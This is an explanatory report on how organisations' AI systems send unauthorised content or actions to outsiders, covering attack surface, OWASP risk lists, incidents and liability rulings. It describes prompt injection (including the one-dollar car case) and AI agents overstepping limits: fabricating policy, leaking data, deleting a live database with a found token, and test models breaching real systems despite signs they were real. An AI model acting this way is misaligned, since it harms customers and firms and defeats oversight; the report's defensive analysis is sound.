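# Unauthorised AI outputs reaching customers and partners, and how generative AI widens an organisation's attack surface

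## What an unauthorised AI output is and how it leaves an organisation

Generative AI is software that produces new text, speech, images or computer code from patterns in large amounts of existing material. Organisations first used it mainly to help staff with drafts, and an employee decided what to do with each one. Many now let it answer customers, send email, pay refunds and exchange data with suppliers, often without anyone checking each message before it goes out.

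An unauthorised AI output is content or an action from an organisation's AI that the organisation has not permitted and that reaches an external party, such as a customer, client, supplier or business partner. Examples include a discount that nobody approved and a reply containing another customer's address. Some of these outputs are ordinary mistakes by the AI, but outsiders cause others deliberately, so the subject is partly one of computer security. Every new route by which an AI system takes in text or sends something out gives attackers another point of attack.

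### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly calculating which token (a word or fragment of a word) is likely to follow everything so far. Its input is called the prompt. In a business system, the prompt usually combines the organisation's standing instructions (the system prompt), the customer's message and any documents the software has added into one stream of text. The model has no built-in way to tell instructions from other material, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

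An AI model cannot send anything on its own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes the AI model, which it treats as an engine, from the AI system, which adds parts such as a user interface or content filters. Outputs leave through the system, so whoever builds the system chooses the routes they can take.

A tool is a function the model can call, such as looking up an order or sending an email. The developer describes each available function in the prompt. When the model produces text in a set format that names a function and gives the details it needs, ordinary software runs the function and adds the result to the prompt. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tools ranging from a calculator to a full desktop computer. A connector is a standing link that lets an AI system read from or write to another service, such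 as a mailbox or a customer database. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for these links, so developers do not have to invent a new method for every service.

Retrieval means searching the organisation's own documents for passages relevant to a question and adding them to the prompt. It makes answers more specific, but McQuillen, Burrett and Potter (2025), in *Two sides of Generative AI risk management*, describe several weaknesses. The search may find an outdated document, broad permissions may bring staff records or financial forecasts into an answer, and a passage may arrive without the caveats that surrounded it. Retrieval also does not confine a model to the documents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, warns that agents with documents and tools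 may still draw on what the model learned in training, often with no sign of it in the answer.

An agent is a language model that takes actions through software over several steps, rather than only replying with text. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) acknowledges that there is no standard definition, and published definitions differ on how much independence the word implies. The basic loop is fairly uniform, though. At each step, the model produces either a tool call or a reply. The result of a tool call becomes part of the prompt and influences the next step.

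In an invented example, a furniture retailer's AI support agent reads a shared inbox, looks up orders, issues refunds of up to £200 per order and sends replies. A customer writes that her oak table arrived with a cracked leg. Her email enters the prompt, and the model produces a call to the lookup tool with her order number. The software returns the record: one table, £180, delivered on Tuesday. A second call fetches the returns policy on damaged goods, and a third refunds £180. The model then writes an apology, and the mail system sends it. The refund and the apology have both left the company without any employee seeing them.

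### What counts as permission

The organisation gives permission through a written policy, the system's settings or an employee's approval of a particular item. Permission is limited to certain kinds of content or action, recipients and channels, and often to a maximum amount. For example, the retailer allows its agent to give order details to the customer who placed the order, but giving the same details to her neighbour is unauthorised.

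An AI output can be authorised even if nobody reviews it, although people often treat "unreviewed" and "unauthorised" as synonyms. Every evening the retailer's system sends messages such as "Your bookcase will arrive on Thursday between 9 and 12", and nobody reads them first. They are authorised because the company decided in advance that delivery updates may go out unread. If the company had also required a supervisor to approve any offer of compensation, an offer sent without that approval would be unauthorised, however reasonable the sum.

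Whether an output is authorised does not depend on whether it is accurate. Suppose a consultancy uses AI to draft a market report, and a partner reads it, approves it and sends it to the client with a growth figure that is out by a factor of ten. The firm still authorised the report, despite the error. An agent that correctly tells a caller which supplier is about to go bankrupt has produced an unauthorised output, because the company never meant to release that information.

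Whether an output is unauthorised does not depend on whether it causes harm. Directors may choose a harsh warranty policy, and an agent that applies it faithfully will send permitted refusals that leave customers worse off. An agent that may write only to customers oversteps if it sends a supplier a thank-you note, even though the note hurts no one. The note is still worth investigating, because whatever let it through could let through something worse.

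These properties often overlap. The retailer permits its agent to state the published returns policy, so a 90-day return period that the model made up is both wrong and unauthorised. Authorisation is harder to judge when permissions are vague. If the system prompt only tells the agent to be helpful and resolve complaints, it is unclear whether the agent may offer a £50 voucher, because nobody set a limit. Whether the company must honour the voucher is a legal question, and a court may hold it to an offer that its own policy forbade.

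### The outbound channels

An outbound channel is any route by which model output leaves the organisation. Channels differ in what can check an output before it leaves (a person, a rule in ordinary code or a second model) and in whether the organisation can retract it. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends human control points throughout an agent's work: live monitoring with the power to interrupt, mandatory approval of some decisions, and auditing and reversal afterwards. Some channels do not allow all of these controls.

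Customer chat leaves only seconds to check a reply. A filter can inspect each one, but having an employee read them all would remove most of the reason for using a chatbot. Voice calls leave even less time, because the caller hears the start of a sentence while the system is still producing the rest. The company can correct an answer in the next message or a later call, but the customer has already received the original and, in chat, may have a screenshot of it.

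Because emails can usually wait, an employee can approve drafts before they are sent, or the system can hold messages for a few minutes so that someone can stop them. Once a message reaches another organisation's mail server, the sender has effectively lost control of it, because recall functions work at best within one organisation's own mail system. After that, the sender can usually only send a correction.

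Documents for clients, such as reports, quotations and contracts, are the most likely to be properly reviewed, because somebody usually signs them and the client expects to wait. How effective the review is depends on how closely the signatory reads. The organisation can issue a corrected version or close access to a shared file, but the client may already have downloaded the original and made a decision based on it.

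An organisation can hold website and social media posts in a queue until its communications team approves them. Deleting a published post does not remove the copies that readers have made.

Software can do much of the checking on payments and account changes by comparing specific details, such as the amount, payee and account number, with set rules. A person can approve large payments. Whether an action can be reversed depends on timing. A company may be able to cancel a refund before it settles, but afterwards it generally needs the recipient's cooperation. A changed delivery address is easy to correct until the order leaves for delivery.

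Web requests are the channel managers are most likely to overlook. When an agent opens a web page, it sends the page's address to an outside server, and that address can include data such as a customer's name or a line from a contract. Employees would not normally see the request. The company's network can block any destination that is not on an approved list, but once a request reaches the outside server, the company cannot get the data back. Sending private data out to someone not entitled to it is called exfiltration, and it can happen through any channel that carries text.

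Messages to partners' systems or agents include purchase orders, stock updates and booking requests. Software on either side can reject a message with the wrong format or an impossible quantity. A plausible but mistaken order for 400 chairs will probably pass, and there may be no person at either end to catch it. Whether it can be cancelled depends on the contract and how far the partner has processed it. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, agents further down a chain accept another agent's invented output as true. When this happens between companies, the firm that made the original mistake may not know who has acted on it.

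Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, notes that every tool call has a real-world side effect and that some are irreversible. A company can often recover money or restore settings, but it can't make a recipient forget what was disclosed. If it prioritises outputs for review by the sums involved, it will therefore tend to neglect those whose errors are hardest to undo.

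### What a generative model adds to the attack surface

The attack surface of a system is all the points at which an outsider can put something into it (entry points), change what it does (powers) or get something out of it (exit points). The *attack surface* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, has the same three parts. An ordinary web form has a few entry points, each with an expected format, and the code behind it does the same thing each time it receives the same input in the same circumstances. A generative model is less restricted in where its input comes from, what format that input takes and how consistently it responds.

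Any text that the model reads is an entry point. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions, and it is indirect when the text sits in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page. Material from inside the company can carry it too. The furniture retailer's checkout has a box for delivery notes, where customers type things like "leave with number 12". Those notes go into the order record, which the lookup tool later puts into the prompt, so a stranger's words reach the model from the company's own database. Chu observes that systems typically return tool results to the model without marking how far to trust them. The survey ranks the surrounding environment (web pages, files and other outside material) as the least trustworthy source of instructions, but finds that most agents treat its content as highly trustworthy.

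An outsider who redirects a model can use any tool the model has access to. Security engineers have an older term, "confused deputy", for a program that is induced to use its powers by someone who lacks them. According to David C, the worst outcome is whatever could happen if the attacker had direct access to the same tools. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the hypothetical example of a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow inherits the agent's powers and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the trusted agent carried out the actions. The usual remedy is least privilege, which means giving a system only the access and powers its present task needs.

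An AI model can also respond differently to the same request, because models commonly choose among likely tokens with some randomness. Small differences in the surrounding text can change the result too. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) illustrates this variation with an airline agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and denies it on the other two. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that when 50 benchmark tasks were repeated under the same conditions, results varied on 18% to 46% of them, depending on the model. In a larger set of 87 tasks, each run five times, one model passed 24 at least once but only 12 every time. These percentages do not carry over to a support desk, because benchmark tasks differ from customer emails, but they are a reason to distrust a single successful trial before launch.

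Variation also helps an attacker, who can try again. Researchers therefore report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed under stated test conditions. At a rate of 1%, someone who sends 100 such emails has about a 63% chance that at least one works, if the attempts are independent.

For the retailer, the whole surface fits in a small table.

| Part | What the agent has | The outsider's position |
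|---|---|---|
| Input | Emails and attachments in the shared inbox | Anyone with the address can write |
| Input | Order records, with delivery notes | Customers type the notes |
| Input | Returns policy | Only staff can edit it |
| Power | Look up any order | Exposes names, addresses and purchases |
| Power | Refund up to £200 per order | Moves money to the card that paid |
| Power | Write in the company's name | Lends weight to whatever the message contains |
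| Exit | Reply email | Goes to whoever wrote in |
| Exit | Refund | Goes to the customer |

The combinations deserve more attention than the single rows. Looking up an order and answering an email are each routine, but together they let a stranger write in with someone else's order number and perhaps receive that person's address. Under least privilege, the lookup tool would return only the orders of a customer whose identity the system has verified. Refunds go back to the card that paid, which limits the risk, but a dishonest buyer could still try to keep both a £180 table and the refund for it.

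The reliability of the £200 limit also depends on where it is set. If it appears only in the system prompt, a persuasive email might outweigh it, because the model reads both as text. If the payment software rejects any higher refund, the limit is a deterministic control, meaning a rule enforced by ordinary code that gives the same decision whatever text the model has read. This stops a £2,000 refund but doesn't help to judge whether a £180 refund is deserved.

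### The OWASP names for the standard risks

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes two lists whose names come up throughout the field. One covers applications of large language models (LLMs), and SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the order of its 2026 edition. The other covers agents, and *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced it. The lists are independent, so entries on the same row do not correspond.

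| No. | LLM applications (2026) | Agentic applications (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Tool misuse |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain risks | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Memory and context poisoning |
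| 7 | Misinformation | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Rogue agents |

Excessive agency means that a system has more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires, as the retailer's agent would if it could also delete orders. Hidden context exposure means that material users were not supposed to see, such as the system prompt, leaks. Vector and embedding weaknesses are flaws in the search system used for retrieval. Unbounded consumption covers floods of requests that run up costs or block the service. Improper output handling means that other software acts on model output without checking it. On the agent list, human-agent trust exploitation means that a confident, polished explanation leads an employee reviewing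 a harmful action to approve it.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would miss the top ten if OWASP ranked LLM risks by recorded incidents alone. OWASP says teams work hard against it, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. That is plausible, but the record would also be short if successful attacks were rare.

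Neither list has an entry for unauthorised output, but such an output can fall under many of the existing entries. A stranger who obtains a customer's address by email may have used prompt injection to cause sensitive information disclosure, and excessive agency may have made this possible. The invented 90-day return period is misinformation, which can occur without an attacker.

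## Reported cases in which AI outputs went wrong without an attacker

Between April 2025 and October 2026, companies and individuals reported cases in which AI systems sent out or did something they should not have, with no attacker involved. The causes fall into five groups: the model invented something, the right recipient got the wrong data, the message went to the wrong recipient, the system had more power than its task needed, or staff relied on a boundary that did not exist. Most cases involve more than one of these. Some rest on one person's account, and several of the people and companies reporting them had a reputation or a product to protect.

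### Invented content

Anysphere, a start-up, makes Cursor, an AI tool for programmers. In April 2025 a bot was answering its customers' support emails under the name "Sam", apparently without an employee reading each reply. When some customers asked why switching between devices logged them out, Sam replied that this was "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that no such policy existed.

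A customer posted about the matter on the forums Hacker News and Reddit, and other users soon reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder, then wrote on Reddit that the bot's answer was incorrect. He apologised and said the company was investigating a bug that logged users out. His admission settles the main facts, but the number of customers who left is less clear. Goldman describes a wave of cancellations without giving a figure, and Cursor did not respond to her request for comment.

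The bot probably had no information about the bug. But a policy change is a believable reason for an unexpected logout, and a language model produces believable text whether or not it is true. Air Canada's chatbot had earlier made a similar error, describing a refund policy that did not exist.

If Sam had been limited to answering account questions with texts that staff had written and approved, it would have had no text about a new login policy, and the question would have gone to a person. This limit would have made the bot less flexible and given the support team more work. A filter for rude language or private data would have let the email through, since it contained neither. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, criticised the company for not telling users that Sam was a bot. Labelling Sam as a bot would not have corrected the reply, though customers might have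 doubted it sooner.

The consultancy Deloitte used generative AI to help produce a A$440,000 report for Australia's federal government. The report contained several errors, some in its citations and reference list. They came to light only after delivery, and a corrected version replaced the original, dated 4 July 2025, on 26 September. Deloitte admitted that it had used AI and agreed to refund part of the fee, according to a news report that the programmer Willison (2025) quotes on his blog alongside the correction note.

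Language models sometimes cite works that don't exist, so the AI is a likely source of the errors. But the admission doesn't establish that the AI made every error, because people get references wrong too.

Sam's email probably went out unread, but somebody at Deloitte presumably approved the report. If so, the report was an authorised output, and the approval missed its mistakes. Deloitte would have caught the faulty references if a person had looked up every cited work before sign-off and checked that it existed and supported the sentence citing it. This takes hours for a long report, but the cost is small next to a fee of A$440,000.

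### Wrong data for the right recipient

The next case may not have been an AI failure. On 28 November 2025 Sridhar Vembu, founder of the Indian software company Zoho, described on X two emails he had received from a start-up. He gave few details of the AI beyond the sender's description of it as a "browser AI agent", which normally means an agent that operates web pages for its user. The agent may have written and sent the first email on its own, or the start-up's founder may have sent its draft without reading it properly.

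That first email offered Zoho the chance to buy the start-up, named a competing bidder and gave that bidder's price. The pitch was meant for Vembu, but he would not normally see a rival's offer, and disclosing one often breaches a confidentiality agreement. He noticed the disclosure himself. A second email then arrived, apparently from the agent, apologising and adding "it was my fault as the AI agent".

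Vembu's post spread widely. The Week's *“It was my fault” AI agent leaks biz secrets to Zoho’s Vembu*, a story from the news agency PTI, does not identify the start-up or the other bidder and reports no legal or commercial consequences. Its account of the emails comes only from Vembu.

Some readers of the post suspected a bluff, or a person using the AI to save face. The suspicion is reasonable because a seller gains when a possible buyer learns of a rival bid and its size, and blaming an AI lets the seller disclose both without taking responsibility. The apology doesn't settle the question, since a person could have typed it and a model will usually write one when asked. If the founder leaked the bid on purpose, this was not a case of unauthorised AI output.

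If the agent was responsible, the simplest safeguard would have been to hold every first email to a new outside address until the sender approved it. The founder would have recognised the rival's name and price at once, and a cold approach about an acquisition can wait an hour. The follow-up email did not undo the disclosure and, if anything, gave Vembu reason to believe the figures were probably genuine.

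### Wrong recipient

Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, set up a personal "CFO" agent on Grok Bot, a product of Elon Musk's AI company. He gave it read-only access to his own bank accounts and asked for a monthly report. According to *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026), he told it to report only to him, in a group chat of his agents that he had named "My Personal Exec Team".

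On its first monthly run, the agent posted the report under Mac's own name in "Exec-team", a channel in his company's Slack workspace. The post gave his balance, savings and largest expenses. Tangermann (2026), in *Man Says He Was Mortified When His AI Agent Posted His Bank*, adds that the post also detailed the costs of a home gym Mac was building in a barn, including drains for the septic tank.

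Mac's head of product noticed the post first and assumed that Mac had meant to share the company's balance. When Mac complained to the bot, it replied with an apology and a promise to delete the post if it was still up. He then disconnected the bot from his Google account, calendars, banking and payments. Mac published the story in October 2026. It rests on his own account and screenshots of his exchange with the bot.

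Mac had connected his work Slack to one of his agents, and all of them shared the same connections. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, describes the agents as sharing one cloud computer. The finance agent therefore had a route into the company that he had never meant to give it, and the two similar names then led to the leak. The agent's read-only access prevented it from moving money but did not limit where it could send what it had read.

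Separate connections for each agent would have prevented the mix-up. If the finance agent had had access to the bank accounts and the private chat but not to Slack, it could not have posted there, however it interpreted the name. Mac's instruction to report only to him was clear enough, but no software enforced it.

Mac's own data went to his colleagues, so this is not quite a case of company information reaching an outsider. Heaton points out that the same fault can also lead an agent connected to a work mailbox to send company information to an employee's personal channel.

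Such connections also stay active between tasks. NewCore, which sells controls for AI agents, gave Grok Bot to its staff and recorded what two of the bots did over five days. According to Heaton, they made 31 requests to services such as email, calendars and Slack while nobody was talking to them, some with the employee's laptop shut. NewCore had set every request to wait for the owner's approval, and no owner did approve one, so the bots obtained no data. Grok Bot's maker told NewCore that the background check-ins were a feature, and the maker added a setting that lets administrators turn them off.

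### Power wider than the task

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor's coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in the company's staging environment. A staging environment is a separate copy of a system where developers test changes. The task did not involve the live database.

The agent kept going after a login credential did not match. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* reports that the agent found an API token (a string of characters that works like a password between programs) in an unrelated file. The token carried full permissions at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, reproduces the command the agent sent to Railway, which deleted the storage volume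 holding the live database in about nine seconds. Crane told Information Age he hadn't known that PocketOS kept its latest backups on the same volume.

In this case, the output that left the organisation was an instruction to a supplier, and the service stopped working for the firm's customers. According to Crane's account in TechRound, people arrived to collect rental cars and staff could not find their bookings. ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly* (2026), a collection of cases from the accountancy body, reports that Crane was monitoring the agent during the deletion but could not stop it.

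Crane at first wrote that the newest backup he could recover was three months old and that every reservation since then was gone. But Railway kept separate disaster backups. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of contacting Crane. Crane said the whole disruption lasted 30 hours. Early reports that the bookings were permanently lost were out of date within days, though Tom's Hardware and others reported the recovery.

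Cooper also confirmed that the token had full permissions and that the agent had used an older entry point to Railway's system, which lacked the usual delay before a deletion takes effect. Railway has since added the delay. The PocketOS case is better supported than the Zoho or Mac cases because a second company, with its own interests, agrees on what happened. However, the account of trouble at the rental counters still comes only from Crane.

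Crane blamed Railway for not asking for confirmation before deleting live data. He wanted a confirmation that an agent could not complete by itself, such as a text message to a person, because an agent can easily type DELETE into a box. A simpler safeguard would have been a token that worked only in the staging environment, because Railway's software would then have refused the request.

The agent's instructions contained a rule about destructive actions. According to the agent's later explanation, which ICAEW quotes, the rule forbade irreversible commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, unless the user explicitly asked for them. A deletion request to a cloud host is not a git command, so the rule, read literally, didn't apply. Crane said, "I thought we were protected".

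### A boundary that was not there

Between July and September 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had permission to attack only within the exercise. Each test set a fictional scenario and asked the model to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts said that the model had no internet access, but the test machines could reach the open internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company and the outside firm that built the tests had misunderstood each other about the setup.

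During tests, AI models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems, including some of their data. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test, Anthropic searched records of about 141,000 test runs and found the first three incidents. When it announced them on 30 July, it had contacted two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic then found a fourth incident among records that its first search had missed. It widened the search to roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

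Anthropic notified the organisations, tightened its test environments and gave METR, an independent evaluation group, access to investigate. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had apparently mistaken real systems for parts of the exercise. In a later, fuller assessment, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly, because they tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real and kept pursuing the task when doing so could cause harm. This is a company's account of its own products, but Anthropic published one of the transcripts, and its revised explanation made the models look worse than the first had.

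Cutting the test machines off from the internet would have stopped all four incidents, as Anthropic itself says. Staff at both companies thought the machines were already cut off, but checking every connection before the tests began would have shown that they were not. Telling the models in the prompt that they had no internet access could not block their connections, and it may have made things worse by giving them a reason to treat whatever they found as simulated.

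The models ran under unusual conditions, without the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released products and with instructions to attack something. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, but a boundary that nobody has checked can also fail in everyday work. ICAEW reports that Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her inbox. She had first tried the arrangement on a small dummy inbox. She later said the real one was so large that the agent lost her original instruction. She stopped it by switching off her computer.

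### What published cases leave out

AI outputs that go wrong often go unreported because nobody notices them. In autumn 2026 the security company Glow found more than 13,000 internal images from over 300 organisations that AI coding agents had published on GitHub, a service where programmers store and share code. Heaton (2026), in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself*, explains that developers had asked the agents for before-and-after pictures of their changes. GitHub's command-line program could not attach a picture to a proposed change, so the agents created new public repositories, put the screenshots there and linked to them. Some showed customers' billing records or unreleased products. The organisations affected presumably included some with security teams, since Ferreira (2026), in *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations*,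 notes that Fortune 500 companies and a leading AI developer were among them.

The leak was easy to miss. Glow found that 93% of the cases were under an employee's personal username, which a company's own checks don't cover. Tools that scan code for passwords don't read text in images. The developers had the screenshots they wanted, so they had no reason to ask where the agent had stored them.

An error becomes public only if someone notices it and chooses to publish it. Vembu, Mac and Crane are company founders who posted about their own experiences, and Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views. A small supplier who receives another customer's price list by mistake may delete it, and the company that sent it has good reason to keep quiet. The public record therefore over-represents cases that are dramatic or funny, or that happened to someone with an audience. A quotation that is wrong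 by 4% is less likely to be reported, though errors of that kind could well cost more in total.

Case reports usually can't give an error rate. Goldman's article on Cursor does not include the number of emails Sam answered correctly, so the false policy could have been one reply in a hundred or one in a million. Anthropic's first disclosure is the exception, with six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. However, that figure comes from security tests with the safeguards switched off, and the search behind it missed an incident.

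The reported causes also need caution, particularly when the evidence is the AI's own apology. Crane quoted his agent as writing that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That may be true, but a model asked why it did something produces a plausible explanation the same way it produces any other text. Anthropic acknowledged that in July it had relied too heavily on what its models wrote about their own beliefs, and for the later assessment it also re-ran them from points partway through the incidents. One model had stopped its attack on realising that the target was real, which Anthropic had at first found encouraging, but in most of the re-runs it continued the attack.

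Companies may also dispute whether an AI caused an incident. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding assistant, had disrupted one of the company's cloud services for 13 hours after an engineer let it try to fix a problem by itself. Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role (a group of permissions), and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a person typing commands. ICAEW reports both accounts without choosing between them. They are compatible, since an agent can only misuse permissions that somebody has given it, and the permissions were wrong in both accounts.

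## Rulings and laws on who answers for what an AI says or does

Most of the companies in those cases apologised, and Deloitte refunded part of its fee, without anyone suing. In court, what the outsider could reasonably believe usually matters more than the limits a company set for its AI. The few published rulings mostly hold companies responsible for what their own AI tells the public.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

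The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. According to the reply, a traveller who had already flown could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel.

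Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied for the reduction on 17 November. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 an airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the page it had linked. The two sides could not agree on a refund.

Air Canada denied liability for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot" and did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. Accounts of the case often present Rivers's interpretation as the airline's own argument, which was vaguer.

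Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation. A claimant must prove that the company owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that the claimant reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers held that an airline owes its passengers such a duty and that this one had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. He found the reliance reasonable because a customer has no way of knowing that one part of a website is right and another wrong. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare.

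He awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The damages appear to be C$20 too low because two of the sums in the decision are each out by C$10 in the airline's favour.

This was not a court decision, as Business Law Today notes, and it does not bind any court or even the same tribunal in a later case. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the matter on paper without a hearing. In an email exchange among law academics, including Daly (2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*), Steve Hedley called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem only superficially.

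It is also unclear how much the case concerns generative AI. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treats the decision as an incremental step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools. But the chatbot may well have been a pre-programmed tool itself. Moffatt used it about three weeks before ChatGPT's release, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked.

### Rulings from 2025 and 2026

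Two German courts went further in May 2026. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued Aesthetify, a company that offers beauty treatments, over statements made by the chatbot on its website. According to DLA Piper (2026), the association alleged that the chatbot had falsely described the company's two doctors, known on social media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, as specialists in aesthetic medicine or surgery. It sought an order to stop the statements and the cost of its warning letter.

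On 12 May the Higher Regional Court of Hamm treated the chatbot's replies as Aesthetify's own conduct. As the law firm Härting explains in *A chatbot gone astray*, a reply that breaks competition law is therefore a breach by the company itself. Unlike in Moffatt's case, the association did not need a customer who had lost money. The ruling may be overturned, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final in June.

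The Munich case concerned the AI summaries that a search engine shows above its results. On 28 May a regional court held the operator directly liable when such a summary makes false factual claims that damage a company's reputation. According to the editors' headnotes to LG München I (2026), the summaries are the operator's own content, so EU legal protections for search engines and hosting services do not cover them. The injured party was the business described in the summary, which could be harmed even if it had never used the AI.

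A Chinese court ruled in favour of an AI developer whose application had promised a user compensation. In June 2025 a man named Liang asked the general-purpose application about a university, and it described a campus that does not exist. When he produced evidence of the error, it replied that it would compensate him if its content was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. It offered 100,000 yuan, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. Liang sued the developer there for nearly 10,000 yuan and lost, and neither side appealed. According to Sixth Tone, the court reasoned that an AI lacks the legal status to make a binding statement of intent, and that the developer had not authorised it to make one on the company's behalf.

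The facts of the Hangzhou case partly explain why its ruling differs from the others. Liang asked a general assistant about a university that its provider didn't run, whereas Moffatt asked an airline's chatbot about that airline's fares. A shop that puts a bot on its website to answer customers would find it much harder to argue that it never meant the bot to speak on its behalf.

Court cases are good evidence of who pays. Like the reported cases, they cannot show how often AI outputs go wrong, because few people would pursue C$650 for fifteen months. They also do not show which controls work. Rivers found Air Canada's care inadequate but did not say what measures would have been enough.

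### Apparent authority and the one-dollar car

Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a company can be bound by someone who has no real permission to act for it, if the company's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the person has that permission. Suppose a furniture shop puts a new employee at the till and privately forbids him to give discounts. If he offers a customer 10% off a lamp, the shop will probably have to honour it, because shops commonly let till staff agree small reductions and the customer could not have known of the ban.

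The doctrine was developed for people, and a chatbot is not a legal person. A judge could extend it by analogy or, as in Moffatt and Hamm, treat the chatbot's words as the company's own. Either way, much would depend on what a reasonable customer would have thought the company was offering.

A hard case arose in December 2023 at a car dealer in Watsonville, California, whose website had a sales chatbot built on ChatGPT. Chris Bakke, a visitor to the site, instructed the chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer. He then asked for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, which cost more than $50,000 new, and said his maximum budget was one dollar. The chatbot agreed in the words he had dictated. Bakke posted the exchange online, and the dealer took the chatbot down. He never got the car, and no court ruled on the exchange.

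Bakke could have pointed out that the dealer had put the chatbot on its site to talk to buyers about cars, and that nothing in the conversation told him it couldn't agree a price. But he could hardly have believed that the dealer was offering a Tahoe for a dollar, especially as he had written the crucial words himself. His instructions were a simple prompt injection, and a person who makes a company's software say something cannot easily claim that it misled him.

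The law on mistakes supports the same conclusion. In many legal systems, a buyer who knows that the seller has made a mistake about a basic term, such as the price, cannot hold the seller to it. Singapore's courts applied this rule in the Digilandmall case after a website listed laser printers worth S$3,854 for S$66 and six buyers ordered more than 1,600 of them. The buyers knew the price was wrong, so they had no contract. Moffatt did not know of any mistake, since a 90-day period for claiming a refund is quite ordinary and the airline's own website had supplied it.

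Many offers will fall between the two. If the dealer's chatbot had taken $3,000 off the Tahoe for someone who just asked about discounts, the buyer could reasonably have believed the offer, since dealers often give discounts of that size. If an attacker had planted the discount in a page the chatbot read, an innocent buyer would still have relied on it in good faith, and the dealer would probably still bear the loss.

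### What regulators and legislators have done

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. When her office announced the signing in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, spoke of chatbots that had encouraged children to harm themselves, but the law covers any kind of harm. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

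Defendants can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or point to someone else's share of the fault. The foreseeability defence may prove substantial. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *AB 316* (2025), accepts that AI systems can behave in ways that neither developers nor deployers can foresee. A retailer whose agent emailed a customer's address to a stranger could not plead that the agent acted alone, but could still argue that nobody had reason to expect it. That argument should weaken as more such incidents become public.

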